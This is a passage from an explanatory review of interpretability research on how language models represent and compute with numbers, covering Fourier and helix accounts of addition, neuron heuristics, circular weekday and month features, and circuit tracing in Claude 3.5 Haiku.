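$$\tfrac1{10}\big[1+2\cos u+2\cos 2u+2\cos 3u+2\cos 4u+\cos 5u\big].$$

Any pattern that depends only on a number's last digit repeats every 10 numbers, so apart from a constant it is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. A lookup table for last digits would therefore also produce sharp Fourier peaks. Zhou and colleagues found four of these five waves. The simplest table, with one direction per digit, would make the wave of period 3⅓ as strong as the wave of period 10. Zhou and colleagues do not list the wave of period 3⅓ among the strongest, so the model probably doesn't use this kind of table.

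A network trained to add does not necessarily develop periodic features, though the toy results might suggest otherwise. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random weights, it reached 94.44 per cent accuracy with no Fourier peaks, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small reached only 53.95 per cent from random weights, but 100 per cent when they gave it number embeddings from a model trained on text. The periodic features therefore came from the text, where people write numbers in base ten, rather than from the addition task.

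This result supports Shah's guess that a network trained on ordinary addition would represent numbers by size. Modular addition, by contrast, seems to produce waves even in very different networks. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) studied a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The model receives pictures of two letters and has to draw the letter that stands for their sum modulo 23. When each letter always had the same picture, the model grokked the task. It used mainly frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9 and combined them as the trigonometric addition formulas require. Kim and colleagues knew the order of the letters and took the formulas from the work on toy networks, so they were checking for a known algorithm in a new architecture. The two experiments differ in too many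 ways to isolate the effect of the wraparound, but both results match what Shah's argument would predict.

Zhou and colleagues also found Fourier peaks in two models that they only prompted, GPT-J and Phi-2. They could not inspect the activations of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, so they relied on these models' wrong answers, 87 to 100 per cent of which were off by a multiple of 10. A model that added digit by digit and sometimes dropped a carry would make such mistakes too, so the behaviour of these three models is weak evidence about their mechanisms. All five models are now outdated.

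### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, made a more specific proposal. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, models released between 2021 and 2024, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activations at the token for a as

$$h_a\approx C\,B(a),\qquad B(a)=\Big(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T=2,5,10,100\Big).$$

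With a single period, the points (a, cos, sin) form a helix, a circle stretched out along a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark also call the shape a helix when there are four periods, each with its own circle. They used linear regression to fit a matrix C that maps this shape into the model's activation space.

Prior knowledge helped the researchers choose the periods. They picked 100 partly because the wave was strong and partly because people write numbers in base ten. The wave of period 2 appeared when they took the Fourier transform over the numbers from 0 to 359, but not when they added 360. The transform of an odd number of points has no wave of period exactly 2. They acknowledge this sensitivity and rely on later tests to justify including the wave.

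The main test is activation patching, which, like interchange interventions, swaps activations between runs. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activations at that number with the helix's prediction for the right number. They measured how much this raised the logit of the right answer. For comparison, they patched in the real activations, an equally large set of principal components, and a polynomial in a. The table gives the largest increase at any layer of GPT-J.

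| Task | Real activations | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix achieves 86 per cent of the effect of the real activations. It does worse than principal components on three of the other tasks, so the model's representations of numbers must have structure that the helix leaves out. Two controls make it unlikely that the formula is flexible enough to fit any data. The helix still worked for numbers left out of the fit, and it had no causal effect when Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting.

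This causal test is more informative than the variance a formula explains. A straight line fitted to GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99 has an R² of 0.997, but this is not strong evidence that the model adds along a number line. The typical error over that range is still about 1.6, and a sum has to be correct to within one half. Adding along the fitted line gave the right answer for fewer than 20 per cent of sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80 per cent right.

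### From the helix to the Clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models add with the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, they traced the process as follows:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token of the prompt.

2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b.

3. Later MLPs, from layer 19 on, read that helix and raise the logit of the answer.

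At some layers, a nine-coordinate helix for a + b reproduced the effect of the last token's activations better than 27 principal components did. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted waves in a, b and a + b to the inputs of the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1 per cent of the total. Replacing the real inputs with these fits preserved about three quarters of the performance.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs carry out the second step, which is the step that would identify the algorithm. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric addition formulas. But the Pizza algorithm also starts with circles for a and b and ends with waves in a + b, so finding these representations doesn't establish that the model uses the Clock algorithm. Nanda and colleagues had a similar gap at the ReLU step, even though their network had only one layer and GPT-J has 28.

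The evidence is also weakest for the model that adds best. Llama 3.1 8B got 98 per cent of the sums right, compared with 80.5 per cent for GPT-J and 77.2 per cent for Pythia, but the helix for a + b had less causal effect in Llama than in the other two. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because its MLPs multiply two signals together.

They also used their account to investigate GPT-J's mistakes. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 per cent. The logits had a strong wave of period 10, which gives high scores to the numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct answer. An analyst who thought only of the method taught at school would probably have attributed the mistakes to faulty carrying, but answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to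 10 or more.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models a few months earlier and concluded that they use no single algorithm for arithmetic. The researchers plotted the activations of individual neurons on a grid of the two numbers in the problem. Many neurons showed simple patterns, which the researchers call heuristics. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the logits of all answers in that range, including 158. Other neurons raise the logits of other sets of numbers that contain 158, and together these neurons make 158 the highest-scoring answer.

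In Llama 3 8B, 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for most of the model's performance on each arithmetic operation. A program compared these neurons with a list of heuristics that the researchers had compiled by looking at plots. It counted a match when the overlap between a neuron's strongest inputs and those the heuristic predicts exceeded 0.6, and it classified 91 per cent of the neurons. Some neurons would match a long enough list by chance, so the results of switching neurons off are better evidence. Switching off all the neurons matched to one heuristic lowered accuracy from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on the sums to which that heuristic applied, and by less on other sums. Switching off neurons from all the heuristics that applied to a particular sum lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number from other heuristics.

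More heuristic neurons applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave slightly less support to the right answer. This contradicted the initial hypothesis that the model fails when too few heuristics apply. Pythia's training checkpoints showed no sign that another mechanism came first. At every checkpoint tested, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

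Nikankin and colleagues describe the Fourier account as only a partial view. But the two accounts can be compatible, because a neuron whose input is a wave can implement a heuristic. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave of period 100 in the answer, peaking at 165, minus 0.59. After ReLU, the neuron is active for answers between 150 and 180, and also between 50 and 80 unless the linear part of the helix rules these out. Similarly, a wave of period 2 produces a neuron that is active for even answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the neurons' inputs, whereas Nikankin and colleagues classified their outputs, so both could be right about the same neuron.

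Together, the neurons narrow down the answer. For example, the range from 150 to 180 contains 31 numbers, of which 16 are even and three end in 8. McCracken and colleagues described modular addition in the same way, as many neurons that each favour a set of answers containing the right one. On that view, a bag of heuristics can be an algorithm. Researchers still disagree about whether waves account for all the heuristics. Waves account for much of GPT-J's addition, but the neuron fits lose a quarter of the performance, and the helix does worse on multiplication and division. Kantamneni and Tegmark also note that the Llama neurons in the heuristics study look unlike those they found in GPT-J.

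Both teams relied on what people know about arithmetic. One took a period from the decimal system. The other, Nikankin and colleagues, wrote their list of heuristics by hand. They call this a limitation and would prefer a method that finds the categories without human bias.

### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, started with a general method. They used the dictionaries of directions that sparse autoencoders learn. Such a dictionary tends to break a circle into many separate directions, one for each part of it, much as it might give each token of a toy network its own entry. Engels and colleagues tried to put the pieces back together:

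1. They grouped dictionary directions that point in similar directions.

2. For each group, they reconstructed the model's activations from that group alone.

3. They plotted the result along pairs of principal components and looked for shapes that need more than one dimension.

In GPT-2-small, this produced 1,000 groups. One contained the days of the week, arranged in order around a circle. Another contained the months, and a third contained the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The method was not given the order of the tokens or a Fourier basis. The calendar order is unlikely to be an accident because, ignoring rotation and reflection, seven points can be arranged around a circle in 360 ways and twelve points in about 20 million.

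People still did much of the work after the automatic step. Engels and colleagues first identified the three circles by eye, and their description of the method mentions circles as an example of a known shape to look for. They then tested whether two statistical scores would have picked out the same groups. For a two-dimensional feature f, the scores are

$$S(f)=\min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b),\qquad M_\varepsilon(f)=\max_{v,c}\,P\Big(|v\cdot f+c|<\varepsilon\sqrt{E[(v\cdot f+c)^2]}\Big).$$

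The score S measures how much one of a feature's two coordinates reveals about the other after a rotation. It is near zero if the feature is really two independent quantities, such as latitude and longitude. The score M is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line, and it is high if the feature is really a mixture of simpler features that are never active together. A circle should have a high S and a low M. When Engels and colleagues ranked the groups of features by S(1 − M), days of the week came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. The scores can therefore produce a shortlist, but a person has to recognise what is on it. This was easy here because the tokens were words like "Monday", whose order everyone knows.

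They also tested whether models use the circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions like "Two days from Monday is", then moved the representation of Monday to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything else in that activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. For this test they fitted a new circle using the known day labels. The plane from the automatic search worked nearly as well in layer 8 of Mistral, where it put the new answer ahead by an average of 2.01 logits, compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle. It also transferred better to other layers. In layer 6, the automatic plane put the new answer ahead by 2.32 logits, while the circle fitted in layer 8 had almost no effect.

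A model can represent something as a circle without being able to calculate with it. GPT-2 represents days and months as circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about as many as it would have by guessing.

### Seven days or a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues also suggested that the weekday circle represents time continuously, because phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, re-examined this in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. (The team is not the one behind InterpBench, whose first author is also called Gupta.)

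Gupta and colleagues drew a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week and moved the model's activation along it in equal steps. Activations in the later layers hardly changed near each day's average but changed abruptly between days. The regions of little change extended inwards and outwards from the curve like seven spokes. Another team had reported smooth changes earlier in 2026, but Gupta and colleagues found that the changes are smooth only when the intervention is close to the output.

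They then looked for anything the model might store between two days. Across 22 clock times, the activation moved at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather produced shifts of a similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, but an equally large move in another direction changed it by one to two hours. Sentences expressing uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", mostly moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than into the gap between the days.

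The circular arrangement of the days holds up under these tests, but the continuous ring probably doesn't. The researchers interpolated the curve between the model's seven points. Gupta and colleagues caution that part of the sensitivity pattern comes from the logits of the weekday names, and that because days are discrete, a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

Two findings from 2026 weaken the inference from a circular representation to a circular algorithm. Correlations in the training data can be enough to arrange cyclic concepts in a circle. Feucht and colleagues also report in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, even though it may represent them on a circle. This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, because moving a point from Monday to Friday changes the day the model counts from,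 whatever method it uses to count. An analyst who knew the toy networks could easily have taken the circle as evidence of the Clock algorithm.

### Addition and line-breaking in Claude

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applies a general method to Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024). The researchers replaced the model's MLPs with a dictionary of sparse features that imitates them, then traced how the features influenced one another on a given prompt. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the approximate size of the answer and another computed its last digit. Some features worked like entries in a small lookup table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The division between approximate size and last digit resembles the one Zhou and colleagues found with Fourier filters, although the tracing method doesn't assume waves. But to label the features, the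 researchers plotted them on a grid of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so they had to know which two quantities to plot and in what order.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), another team at Anthropic studied how the same model decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model must track how many characters are in the current line and judge whether the next word will fit. Its dictionary features each respond to a range of character counts, and together they follow a curve that bends through several dimensions. Attention heads rotate this curve to line it up with a similar curve for the line width, which lets the model detect that the end of the line is near.

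This task is a better test of discovery than addition because nobody had a textbook algorithm for it. But character count is still a simple number, and once the researchers suspected that it mattered, they could average the activations for each count and see the curve. The automatic step produced the features, but the researchers chose character count as the variable to order them by.

### When there is no formula

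Most of what a language model does has no such variable. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, propose a method that doesn't require the analyst to choose an output to explain. For each of 300 ambiguous questions, they sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-8B. They described each answer in two ways, by its meaning and by how strongly the model's internal features contributed to it, and then grouped answers that were similar in both. The procedure minimises

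$$H+\beta_e D_e+\beta_a D_a,$$

where H increases with the number and evenness of the groups, D_e and D_a measure the differences in meaning and mechanism within groups, and the two weights determine how fine the grouping is.

The result is a set of groups, each with associated features, for an analyst to investigate. Unlike the Clock, it contains no steps that someone could carry out by hand. It is also harder to tell whether the groups are right. At a similar level of detail, the method had the lowest combined difference in meaning and mechanism in 94 per cent of settings, but it was designed to minimise that combination, while the methods it was compared with used only one of the two. Interventions on the features provide better evidence. Cho and colleagues report that these can shift the model towards a chosen group of answers, which shows that the features affect its answers but not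 how the model computes with them.

A failed search would also be hard to recognise. GPT-2-XL trained from random weights had a flat spectrum but still got 94 per cent of sums right. Zhou and colleagues could interpret the missing peaks because they knew the correct answers and saw that many mistakes were off by one. For a behaviour without a formula, a flat spectrum could mean that the model has no periodic structure, or that the analyst has listed the inputs in the wrong order, as happens when multiplication is analysed in the ordinary token order.

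Failures are harder to notice with general methods, because these methods always return something. Engels and colleagues were unsure why they had not found more interpretable shapes. There might be few of them, the shapes might need more than two dimensions, the grouping might be too weak, or the researchers might have failed to understand some of the high-scoring groups. Small choices also affected the ranking. When the researchers combined their two scores differently, the months fell from 28th to 105th, so someone who inspected only the first 50 groups would have missed the months' circle.

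Engels and colleagues checked that their method could find circles in artificial data, which at least shows that it can succeed. The weekday circle could serve as a similar check in a real model, since a search that misses it is probably too weak. But both checks use a shape the analyst already has in mind. In a harder check, someone else would add several unfamiliar shapes to a model's activations, without saying how many, and count how many the analyst finds and describes correctly.
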